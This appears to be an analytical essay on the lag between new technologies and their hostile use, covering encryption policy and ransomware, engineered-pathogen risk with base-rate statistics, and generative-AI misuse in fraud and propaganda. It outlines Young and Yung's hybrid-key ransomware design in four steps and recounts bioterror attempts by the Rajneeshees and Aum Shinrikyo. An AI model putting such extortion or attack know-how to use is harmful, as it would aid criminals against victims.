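In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone may know and a private one that never leaves its owner. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. The public key is like an open padlock that its owner hands out, which anyone can snap shut on a box but only the owner can open.

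The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, found a practical way to do this, which became known as RSA. A toy version uses 3 and 33 as the public key and 7 as the private key. To send the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. To work out the 7, an eavesdropper has to know that 33 is 3 times 11. Finding those factors is easy for 33, but for numbers of several hundred digits it was far beyond any computer.

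Before the 1970s, encryption was mostly the business of governments. Vermeer's "solely" is slightly too strong, since merchants used telegraph codes and American liquor smugglers sent radio messages in cipher in the 1920s. Government codebreakers read many of the smugglers' messages, but they could not have read messages encrypted with well-made RSA. Publishing such methods mattered more than discovering them, since mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the same methods a few years before they were published, and the agency kept that work secret until 1997.

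The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, saw public cryptography as a threat to its work. According to Vermeer, it tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. It then warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a planned symposium would break arms export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to universities instead, and they accepted a limited national security review of research.

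### The dispute of the 1990s

That agreement broke down once businesses and ordinary computer users wanted encryption too. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt email. It soon spread abroad. Because American law classed strong encryption as a munition, prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996.

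Companies could export only weak encryption or products that kept a spare key for the authorities. The rules did not cover printed books, so dozens of volunteers scanned a later version of PGP from paper and put it on a server in Norway.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key and release their halves under a court order. Few people bought phones with the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use its encryption while blocking the government's access.

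The police had good reasons to want access. The National Academies listed cases that depended on wiretaps, including a Chicago gang's plan to shoot down an airliner for Libya and a defence fraud inquiry that led to 65 people being convicted. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* quotes the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, telling senators that encryption without spare keys would "devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism". The National Academies nevertheless concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Within a few years, legislation and court cases had largely ended the export controls.

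### Denning and Baugh's forecast

Both sides were arguing with very little data. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and William Baugh, of the defence contractor SAIC, surveyed investigators about how often criminals used encryption and reported the results in their *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997). The FBI's computer forensics team estimated that encryption appeared in 5 to 6 percent of 2,000 cases in 1996. Denning and Baugh applied the lower rate to estimates of all such cases and arrived at 250 to 500 involving encryption in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. They estimated that the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year.

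Encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about. Suspects handed over keys, or the police guessed passwords or found other evidence. Japanese police read Aum Shinrikyo's encrypted records after finding the key on a floppy disk. A few cases stalled. In one, an eleven-year-old boy had killed himself after being sexually abused, and for over a year the police had been unable to read the electronic organiser that might have named his abuser.

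Denning had been a leading academic supporter of controls. After the survey, she stopped taking a position, as Garfinkel reported in *Encryption expert revises views* (1997). She and Baugh asked for better data, and Congress later required officials to report how often they encountered encryption in wiretaps and whether it kept them from understanding what they intercepted. The table combines state and federal wiretaps.

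| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Not deciphered |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16 | 0 |
| 2003 | 1 | 0 |
| 2004 | 2 | 0 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2021 | 359 | 332 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

The early figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, whose *Wiretap Report 2003* recorded a single case. The 2015 figures come from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and the 2020 figures from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The last three rows come from the Administrative Office's *Wiretap Report 2021*, its report for 2024 and its *Wiretap Report 2025*.

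Wiretaps are an imperfect check on Denning and Baugh's estimate, which was of cases involving stored files. Still, at their growth rates, the 12 intercepts that Freeh said encryption had frustrated in 1996 would have grown to between about 90 and 380 by 2001. The official count for that year was zero. From 2000 to 2011, officials encountered encryption in 109 wiretaps and got past it every time, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*. Blaze noted that there were at least 3,194 criminal wiretaps in 2010 alone.

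The increase came about twenty years after the forecast. Between 2015 and 2020 the number of wiretaps that encountered encryption rose thirtyfold, nearly doubling each year, although 2015 was an unusually low starting point. By 2025 about 30 percent of authorised wiretaps encountered encryption, and officials failed to decipher more than nine in ten of those. The number of encrypted wiretaps fell that year only because there were fewer wiretaps overall.

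Denning and Baugh expected most criminals to use whatever encryption came built into popular products rather than install their own. That is roughly what happened after WhatsApp, the messaging service, turned on full encryption for all its users in 2016. The growth rate they predicted was wrong for the years that followed their testimony because those products arrived later than they expected.

The FBI argues that the wiretap reports understate the problem. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said that agents who expect encryption do not pursue a wiretap, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). A spokesman repeated the point the next year (The Washington Times, 2016). This may well explain why the count was so low in 2015, but it is a poor explanation for the years before 2012, when officials were deciphering every encrypted tap they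 reported and had little reason to give up in advance. The reports also leave out intelligence wiretaps, where encryption may have caused trouble earlier.

An investigation can succeed even when police don't decipher a message. Police had made 5,633 arrests from the wiretaps in the 2025 report, 3 percent more than a year earlier, even though there were 24 percent fewer taps. Convictions fell by 30 percent, but many of these cases had yet to reach trial.

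### From the AIDS Trojan to public-key extortion

In December 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, posted about 20,000 floppy disks to people in many countries, including researchers who had attended a conference on AIDS. The disks held a questionnaire about the user's risk of infection and a hidden program. After the computer had restarted 90 times, the program scrambled the names of the files and displayed a demand for at least $189, payable to a post office box in Panama.

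The AIDS Trojan failed as extortion because it used the same key to scramble and unscramble data, and that key was inside the program. Specialists extracted the key and gave victims a free repair tool.

Adam Young, a student at Columbia University, and Moti Yung, a cryptographer at IBM, worked out that any attack of this kind would fail. *Cryptovirology* (1996) gives a short proof. A victim can copy and examine everything in a malicious program. If the program contains all the information needed to undo the damage, the victim has that information too. If it does not, and the attacker does not hold the missing information either, nobody can undo the damage and the attacker has nothing to sell.

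A public key removes this symmetry. The program carries only the public key, which can lock the files but not unlock them. The attacker keeps the private key, so the victim cannot recover the files even by reading every line of the program.

The simplest version has a weakness from the criminal's point of view. Once one victim has paid for the private key, that person can publish it and free everyone else. Young and Yung described a way round this:

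1. On each computer, the program makes up a fresh random key and locks the files with it, using an ordinary fast cipher.
2. It encrypts that random key with the attacker's public key and erases the original.
3. The victim sends the encrypted key to the attacker along with the ransom.
4. The attacker decrypts it with the private key and sends back the random key, which works on that one computer and no other.

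The attacker never releases the private key, so a victim who pays cannot help other victims recover their files. The attacker can also restore the files, which gives victims a reason to pay that they would not have if the data had been destroyed.

Young and Yung built a working example for the Macintosh and tested it in isolation. They recommended frequent backups, since a victim with a recent copy of the files would not need to pay. In a 2017 article, also called *Cryptovirology*, they recalled that some people in their audiences over the years had agreed that the threat was real. Others had said that the attack was no more useful to a criminal than deleting the hard drive, or that no victim would ever pay. An expert on computer viruses judged their 2004 book on the subject to be of "little practical use".

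Criminals were already starting to prove that reviewer wrong. Gpcode, a program that appeared around 2005, at first used ciphers weak enough for antivirus companies to break. By 2006 its makers had switched to RSA, though with a key short enough for one company to crack, and in 2008 they lengthened it. Criminals had begun using public keys for extortion about ten years after Young and Yung's paper, and even then they made little money from it.

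### Cryptocurrency and the problem of payment

Collecting the money was the difficult part. An extortionist with thousands of victims needs a payment method that works in many countries, hides who receives the money, and doesn't let victims take it back. Popp's post office box helped the police find him. Later extortionists used online currencies such as e-gold, but the operators of these currencies kept records and could be charged by American prosecutors. Prepaid vouchers were harder to trace, but each was worth at most a few hundred dollars.

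In 1996 Young and Yung wrote that such attacks could cost victims dollars directly "if electronic money is implemented". Bitcoin, which began in January 2009, suited extortionists better than earlier payment systems because no company ran it. Nobody could refuse or reverse a payment, and users could receive money without giving a name.

CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013 and combined strong public-key encryption with payment in bitcoin. It usually demanded about $300. By April 2014 it had infected more than 234,000 computers, and by one estimate its victims paid $27 million in the first two months. In 2014 police in several countries seized the network that spread it. Investigators also recovered CryptoLocker's private keys, so many victims got their files back without paying.

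The timing supports the idea that cryptocurrency was what ransomware had been missing. American financial institutions filed their first reports of ransomware payments in 2013, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. FinCEN also found that 97 percent of the payments reported for 2022 to 2024 were in bitcoin.

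But by 2013, far more people also kept valuable files on computers that were always online, and criminals could rent networks of infected machines to reach them. CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid vouchers, so it could have collected some $300 ransoms without bitcoin. The 97 percent figure shows which payment method extortionists prefer, and some might have managed with another. However, vouchers could hardly have been used for the ransoms of hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies later paid. Cryptocurrency was therefore essential to the industry that followed, though probably not to the first profitable ransomware.

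The United States and Britain attributed the worst known outbreak, WannaCry, to the government of North Korea, which denied responsibility. In May 2017 WannaCry spread by itself from computer to computer and locked more than 200,000 of them in over 150 countries. It exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had found and kept to itself until someone leaked the details. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

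WannaCry collected about $140,000, less than a dollar for each computer it locked. Its makers gave nearly all victims the same few bitcoin addresses, so they could not easily tell who had paid. Word soon spread that paying did not bring files back.

| Date | Hiding communications | Locking files for ransom |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1976–77, public-key cryptography | 1976–77, public-key cryptography |
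| General availability | 1991, PGP | 1991, PGP |
| First hostile use by a state actor | Long before 1976, with older ciphers | By 2017, North Korea |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | By the 1920s with older ciphers; by 1995 with computer encryption, Aum Shinrikyo | 1989 with an older cipher; about 2006 with public keys |
| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | None clearly established | None |

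Criminals first used public keys for extortion about 15 years after PGP made them generally available, and on a large scale after 22 years. The large-scale use began less than five years after bitcoin launched. A forecaster in 2000 who looked only at cryptography could have concluded that ransomware was a failed idea, when it needed another technology that did not yet exist.

### What victims pay

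FinCEN counted about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments for 2023, the highest yearly total it has recorded, and $734 million for 2024. It reports a total of about $2.4 billion for 2013 to 2021, but its description of the data gives $1.56 billion for incidents in those years. All these figures come from reports that financial institutions file under American law. They omit unreported payments and include some that victims attempted but did not complete.

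Bitcoin records every transaction publicly, so investigators can add up payments to addresses they have linked to extortionists. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $820 million in ransomware payments worldwide in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that this was 8 percent less than in 2024.

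That fall may not be real, because the 2024 figure of $892 million is a revised one. Chainalysis first put it at $813 million and raised it as it identified more payments. The first count for 2025 was slightly higher than the first count for 2024. The company expects the 2025 total to rise too, to about $900 million, so it is fairer to describe payments as roughly level.

Ransom payments stayed level even though gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks, because a smaller share of victims paid. Chainalysis put that share at 28 percent, a record low. It attributes the decline to better preparation by companies and pressure from regulators, but warns that AI and stolen passwords are making it easier to break in.

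The newest figures come from Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly 80 percent of its cases ended without a payment, according to *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Among those who paid, the median payment was $400,000 and the average about $1 million. These figures cover only Coveware's clients, who are probably larger than the typical victim. Chainalysis put the median payment for 2025 at under $60,000.

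Backups have weakened the original attack, as Young and Yung expected, and many gangs now copy a company's files and threaten to publish them instead of encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) dates this method to an early 2021 campaign by the gang CL0P and estimates that nearly a quarter of the campaign's more than 100 victims paid. Victims have since learned that they cannot check whether a thief has deleted the data. In 2026 someone leaked one such gang's internal chats, which included the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

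Attackers who use this newer form of extortion do not need to encrypt the victim's files with public-key cryptography, but they still need a way to collect the money. Cryptocurrency has therefore proved the more lasting of the two tools.

### Harm and protection

Ransoms are a small part of what ransomware costs. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what Chainalysis counted in ransoms worldwide that year. Attacks can also contribute to deaths. A London hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that this had happened to one of its patients after a 2024 attack on its blood-testing supplier.

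Encryption also secures bank transfers, medical records, software updates and private messages for billions of people. Properly encrypted files are useless to an extortionist who steals them. Americans alone spend over a trillion dollars a year in online shops that depend on encryption. No one knows how much of this trade would survive with weak encryption, but losing even a small part would cost more than ransomware does.

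Stricter controls would probably not have prevented ransomware. A spare key for the government helps only if the user hands one over, and extortionists would not. Export rules could not contain a method that anyone could look up. Young and Yung's example, including its own version of RSA, took up less than seven kilobytes, about as much as three pages of text. They wanted computer owners to control access to encryption tools, and warned that building these tools into operating systems would let virus writers use them without understanding them. CryptoLocker's makers later used the encryption functions built into Windows, but removing those functions would also have taken them away from legitimate programs.

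The controls that governments imposed also caused harm. To satisfy the export rules, engineers built weak modes into common software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to use them. In 2023 other researchers found similar weaknesses in a radio standard that police and emergency services use. Vermeer also cites some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals.

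Hidden communications are a harder case than ransomware because a spare key would help the police read them. It would also be a target for thieves and foreign spies. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into U.S. telephone networks and reached systems that carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps.

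## Biotechnology

Few people foresaw ransomware, but many have long feared an attack with a genetically engineered organism. No such attack is known to have happened as of December 2026. Scientists have been able to move genes between organisms since 1973, so biotechnology is a censored case, in which the lag from capability to attack is known only to be at least 53 years.

### Genetic engineering and the Soviet programme

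In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put the result, known as recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists feared that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill, so they paused the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. They discussed accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Companies were starting to sell the enzymes that cut DNA, so trained laboratories could buy what they needed from about 1975. Gene-editing kits for hobbyists came roughly forty years later.

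The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, using germs found in nature. Its leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Four months later the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a top-secret 1971 order to set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the new weapons research. FAS's *Biopreparat* dates the organisation's founding to 1973, and other accounts say 1974, so it probably took a few years to start work after the order.

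The Soviet state committed to genetic engineering about two years before Cohen and Boyer's experiment, if the 1971 order is the right starting point. Biologists were already learning to cut and join DNA, and Soviet scientists could see where the work was heading.

Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Soviet biology was far behind Western biology, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists described his motives similarly.

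Distrust of the United States also helped the programme's supporters. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, but the KGB told Soviet scientists that it continued in secret. Until mid-1971, American agencies also sent false reports of a hidden programme through a double agent. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the American deception did not affect the Soviet decision.

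The expanded Soviet programme had 40 to 50 facilities. By 1990 it had tested 13 biological agents along with the means to deliver them, but Leitenberg reports that its stockpiles still held only genetically unmodified strains. Its laboratories did alter some organisms, for example to resist medical treatment, but apparently never turned any of them into a finished weapon.

This account depends on a narrow set of sources. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a history of the programme together, so their separate papers are not independent evidence. Most of their informants worked for Biopreparat and had no access to high-level military decisions. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

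The confirmed uses of biological weapons by states involved ordinary germs, not engineered ones. Germany infected animals in the First World War, and Japan spread plague and other diseases in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Even if the Soviet Union had stockpiled engineered germs, making a weapon is different from attacking with it. The 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk was also not an attack but an accident, which killed at least 66 people.

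### Attacks with ordinary germs

Private attackers have also used naturally occurring pathogens. In 1933 a man in Calcutta had his half-brother murdered with plague bacteria. Half a century later, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh who had built a commune in Oregon carried out the first large attack.

The Rajneeshees wanted to win control of the county government in the election of November 1984, but local voters heavily outnumbered them. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) describes how Ma Anand Sheela, secretary to the group's guru, decided to make those voters too ill to vote. A nurse who ran the commune's medical services grew salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. That September, members of the group contaminated food in ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles. The outbreak made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital,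 but nobody died, and the Rajneeshees still lost the election.

Health investigators concluded in November 1984 that restaurant staff had caused the salmonella outbreak in The Dalles, Oregon, by handling food badly. The following February, Congressman James Weaver argued that the poisoning was deliberate, and critics called him paranoid. He was proved right only when members of the Rajneeshee commune confessed during other criminal investigations.

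Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group behind the sarin attacks, tried biological weapons first. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews that Richard Danzig's team conducted with members of the group. In 1990 Aum produced an estimated 450 tons of liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin, a powerful bacterial poison, and released large amounts of it around Tokyo, but nobody fell ill. One member reportedly slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

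In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax bacteria in the Kameido district of Tokyo, but it used a vaccine strain, which does not cause the disease in people. Neighbours made 118 complaints about a foul smell on a single day in July, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. Officials treated the matter as a nuisance. The police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack of 1995.

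Two members told Danzig's team that they had known this and had planned to make the strain dangerous by "genetic engineering". Bleek finds no concrete evidence that they had what they needed, and thinks the task was almost certainly beyond them. This may be the closest any private group has come to an attack with an engineered organism, though the group seems to have had little more than an intention.

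The anthrax letters of 2001 were the first biological attack in the United States to cause several deaths. *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (Mauroni, 2026) counts five deaths and 17 recoveries. Some other accounts give 17 as the total number of cases, apparently by leaving out the dead. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The anthrax was a natural strain. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists the letters as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous germ in those years.

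| Date | Engineered organisms | Ordinary germs |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1973, recombinant DNA | Not applicable |
| General availability | About 1975, for trained laboratories | Not applicable |
| First hostile use by a state actor | None confirmed | By 1915, Germany |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | None known | By 1933, Calcutta |
| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | None known | 1984, Rajneeshees |

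As of 2026, there has been no public report of an attack with an engineered organism, although KFF Health News' *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) describes a rise in arrests of American government scientists who study viruses. Some people suspect that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but such an escape would be an accident rather than an attack.

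### How many biological attacks there have been

Counts of biological attacks differ mainly because some include threats and failed plots. *From pandemics to preparedness* (Okon, Ugwu and colleagues, 2025) cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) starts from an earlier review that lists terrorism and ordinary crime separately. It compares that review with other estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year and settles on about one a year.

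| Count | Years | Incidents | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, cited by Okon and colleagues | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Terrorist incidents, cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Crimes, cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1990–2015 | 24 | 0.9 |
| Events, including plots and threats, in Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |

The highest figure comes from the database that Tin and colleagues used for their count of chemical events. About half of its 123 biological events involved ricin or botulinum toxin, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. Four involved sewage. The 123 events killed 19 people in total, an average of 0.15 per event, compared with 2.2 per chemical event.

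Even the lowest count consists mostly of small incidents, which a forecaster estimating a base rate for serious attacks would have to discard. That would leave the Rajneeshee poisonings and the anthrax letters, plus Aum's failed attacks if attempts are included. Two or three cases in half a century are too few to show whether the rate is rising or falling.

The counts may also miss attacks. Officials at first blamed careless cooking for even the largest one, and they would be less likely to recognise a smaller poisoning with a common germ.

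### Why they are rare

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that biological weapons are slow, difficult and expensive to develop, and that they rarely work as well as their makers expect. She studied the American and Soviet programmes, smaller ones in Iraq and South Africa, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult's. Germs are alive, so they can change or die during handling. Working with them takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down.

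One of her examples is a controversial bird flu experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book. The published article was eight pages long, and someone who had only those pages would lack most of what the team had learned. The United States and the Soviet Union had trouble moving production even between their own sites, with the original staff and documents.

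Some of her reviewers were not fully convinced. Alex Spelling, a historian, thought her claim that the two superpowers gained little was open to dispute, depending on how success was measured. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, suggested that the Soviet programme made more progress than Iraq's because its scientists had more freedom. She replied that Soviet scientists had little freedom, and that South African scientists had a great deal of it and still failed, partly because their director used the programme to enrich himself. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument would still hold after CRISPR, a much easier method of editing genes that appeared in 2012, when the book was nearly finished.

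The argument that skill matters is strongest for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts something as a biological weapon only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered, and she excludes the Rajneeshees because theirs could not. Yet the Rajneeshees made 751 people ill with a nurse in charge and a small converted shed for a laboratory. If attacks of that kind need so little skill, lack of skill cannot be the main reason they are rare. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) asks why countries have so seldom used biological weapons in war, and it likewise treats the difficulty of making them as a good but incomplete answer.

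Another reason is that few people want to spread disease. Most violent groups have a cause and need supporters, whom an epidemic might also kill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie name only a few groups that wanted to destroy most or all of humanity, among them Aum and R.I.S.E., a small American group that planned to contaminate Chicago's water in 1972. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, about three in ten million would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. That figure is a judgement, since there are hardly any cases to calculate it from.

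Fear of discovery has also held attackers back. Aum did not order germs from the collections that supply researchers, apparently because it feared the police might trace the purchase. In late 1990, after the police arrested three of its leaders over a land deal, it dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. But the authorities failed to recognise either Aum's releases or the Rajneeshees' poisonings when they happened. The risk of being caught probably does more to discourage people from obtaining dangerous germs than to stop those who already have them from using them.

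Finally, as with poison gas, attackers have easier ways to kill. Turner and colleagues note that terrorists strongly prefer conventional weapons, and cite an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks. Aum turned to sarin after its attempts to use germs failed. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

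It is hard to say which of these reasons matters most. Bleek counts only two known private efforts to make germs and spread them through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters. If many people wanted to attack with germs and lacked only the skill, there would probably be many more failed attempts. This suggests that few people want such weapons or think them worth the trouble. However, people who expect to fail may never try, so a lack of skill can also keep the number of attempts low.

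The answer matters for forecasts. If skill is the main obstacle, tools that make laboratory work easier could lead to many more attacks. If few people want to attack this way, the same tools would make less difference, although one capable person with better tools could still do great harm.

### What 53 years without an attack can show

An attack with an engineered organism could have a substantial chance of happening even though none has occurred in 53 years. The simplest estimate of the annual risk is the share of years with an attack, but here that share is zero, which would wrongly imply that an attack is impossible.

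A more useful calculation is how high the risk could have been without making 53 quiet years very surprising. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same number, p, every year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of 53 years without an attack is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 53 times. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^53 = 0.05

and p comes to about 5.5 percent. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of years: 3/53 is 5.7 percent. The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

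This figure is a 95 percent upper bound. If the true risk were any higher, the chance of 53 years without such an event would have been less than about one in twenty. The bound is not a best estimate, since a risk of one in a million would fit the data even better.

Getting a single estimate requires an assumption about the risk before looking at the record, which statisticians call a prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. His rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1/55, or 1.8 percent. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values close to 0 and 100 percent. It adds a half to the events and one to the years, which gives 0.5/54, or 0.9 percent.

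| Method | Annual risk, counting from 1973 | Chance of an attack within ten years at that risk | Annual risk, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years with an attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper bound, rule of three | 5.7% | 44% | 21% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.8% | 17% | 6.3% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.9% | 9% | 3.3% |

Laplace's estimate is twice the Jeffreys estimate, although both use the same 53 years, because with so little data the result depends heavily on the choice of prior. Neither prior includes any information about biology or terrorism. Laplace's starts from an average risk of 50 percent a year, which anyone at Asilomar would have thought absurd.

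The starting date matters even more. Someone who thinks outsiders could not realistically have engineered a germ before CRISPR might count only the 14 years since 2012. All three non-zero estimates then more than triple. The shorter record provides less evidence that the danger is small, but it does not show that the danger has grown.

Counting attacks instead of years does not solve the problem, because it gives almost the same upper bound. None of the 33 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019 is known to have involved an engineered organism, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/33, or 9 percent, on the share of attacks that involve one. Multiplying this by 0.66 attacks a year gives 6 percent a year.

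All these calculations assume that the risk has stayed constant, but it has probably changed, since genetic engineering was a specialist's craft in the 1970s and is now routine. If the annual risk had doubled every ten years, an attack would have been so unlikely in the early decades that the absence of one then would be weak evidence about today's risk. The 53 years would be about as informative as 15 years at today's risk, and the upper bound for today would be around 20 percent. Better safeguards could also have reduced the risk, in which case the bound for today would be below 5.7 percent.

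Millett and Snyder-Beattie faced the same problem with states. They found 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons in the 85 years from 1915 to 2000, or about 20 percent a year. Most of these came before the Biological Weapons Convention, and many during world wars, so they halved the figure to 10 percent. Lowering it was reasonable, but the data don't show that it should be lowered by half.

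The evidence would be weaker still if some attacks went unrecognised. If investigators could have identified only half of all attacks with engineered organisms, the upper bound would double to about 11 percent. Scientists can now read a germ's full genetic sequence and look for signs of alteration, but they could not do this routinely in the first decades of the record.

The bound also covers attacks of any size, from one sick person to a pandemic. To estimate the risk of the largest attacks, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used studies of past chemical and biological terrorism, which found that attacks killing ten times as many people are about a third as likely. If this pattern holds for larger attacks, each tenfold increase in size accounts for about three times as many expected deaths as the one before, so most of the expected deaths come from attacks larger than any yet seen. Extending the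 pattern that far is speculative, since none of the attacks studied started an epidemic, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer their results only as rough guesses.

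## Generative AI since 2017

People misused generative AI almost as soon as they could get it, whereas biotechnology has gone 53 years without a known attack using an engineered organism. AI-generated images, voices, text and computer code became good enough to misuse at different times, so each kind of harm has its own timeline.

### Deepfakes and fraud

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, a doctoral student in Montreal, and his colleagues published a method for generating realistic images in which one neural network makes pictures and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses added. The videos appeared about three years after the 2014 paper, although the early face-swapping programs mostly used a simpler and older kind of network.

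A free app released in January 2018 let people who could not program do the same. The first hostile use therefore came slightly before the technology was generally available. Brundage and colleagues published their forecast of malicious uses of AI a month after the app appeared. By 2023, schoolboys in several countries were using similar apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

Swindlers were using cloned voices by 2019, if an insurer's account is right. The head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a caller who sounded like his German boss, and the insurer believed that software had imitated the voice. A better-documented case is from January 2024, when a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other people on screen were deepfakes. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks, grades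 the use of AI as confirmed in the Arup case but only as suspected in a fake kidnapping of April 2023, in which the caller supposedly cloned a daughter's voice.

More recent frauds use AI to talk to victims. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make the video calls that the software could not. The apps charged users to keep messaging, but Anthropic does not say how much money they lost.

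### Influence operations

Propagandists first used AI to make faces for people who did not exist. In 2019 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts with AI-generated profile photographs, and it linked the network to a media company in the United States. In 2020 people connected to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran propaganda for the state, used similar faces for the invented editors of a news site.

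Influence operations later used language models to write their articles. Anthropic describes nine that used Claude. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, changing its politics to suit whoever was paying. In another, a man in Bangladesh built a program that produced invented news in batches for rural viewers who could barely read, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

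Few of these operations reached a large audience. Anthropic rated the reach of eight of them on a scale from one, for a single community on one platform, to six. Seven scored three or less. The French agency's network scored two because its articles drew almost no readers outside its own fake accounts.

The exception was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which scored four and broadcast its material daily on a local FM station. AI made the scripts cheaper to write, but the operation reached listeners because it already had a radio station.

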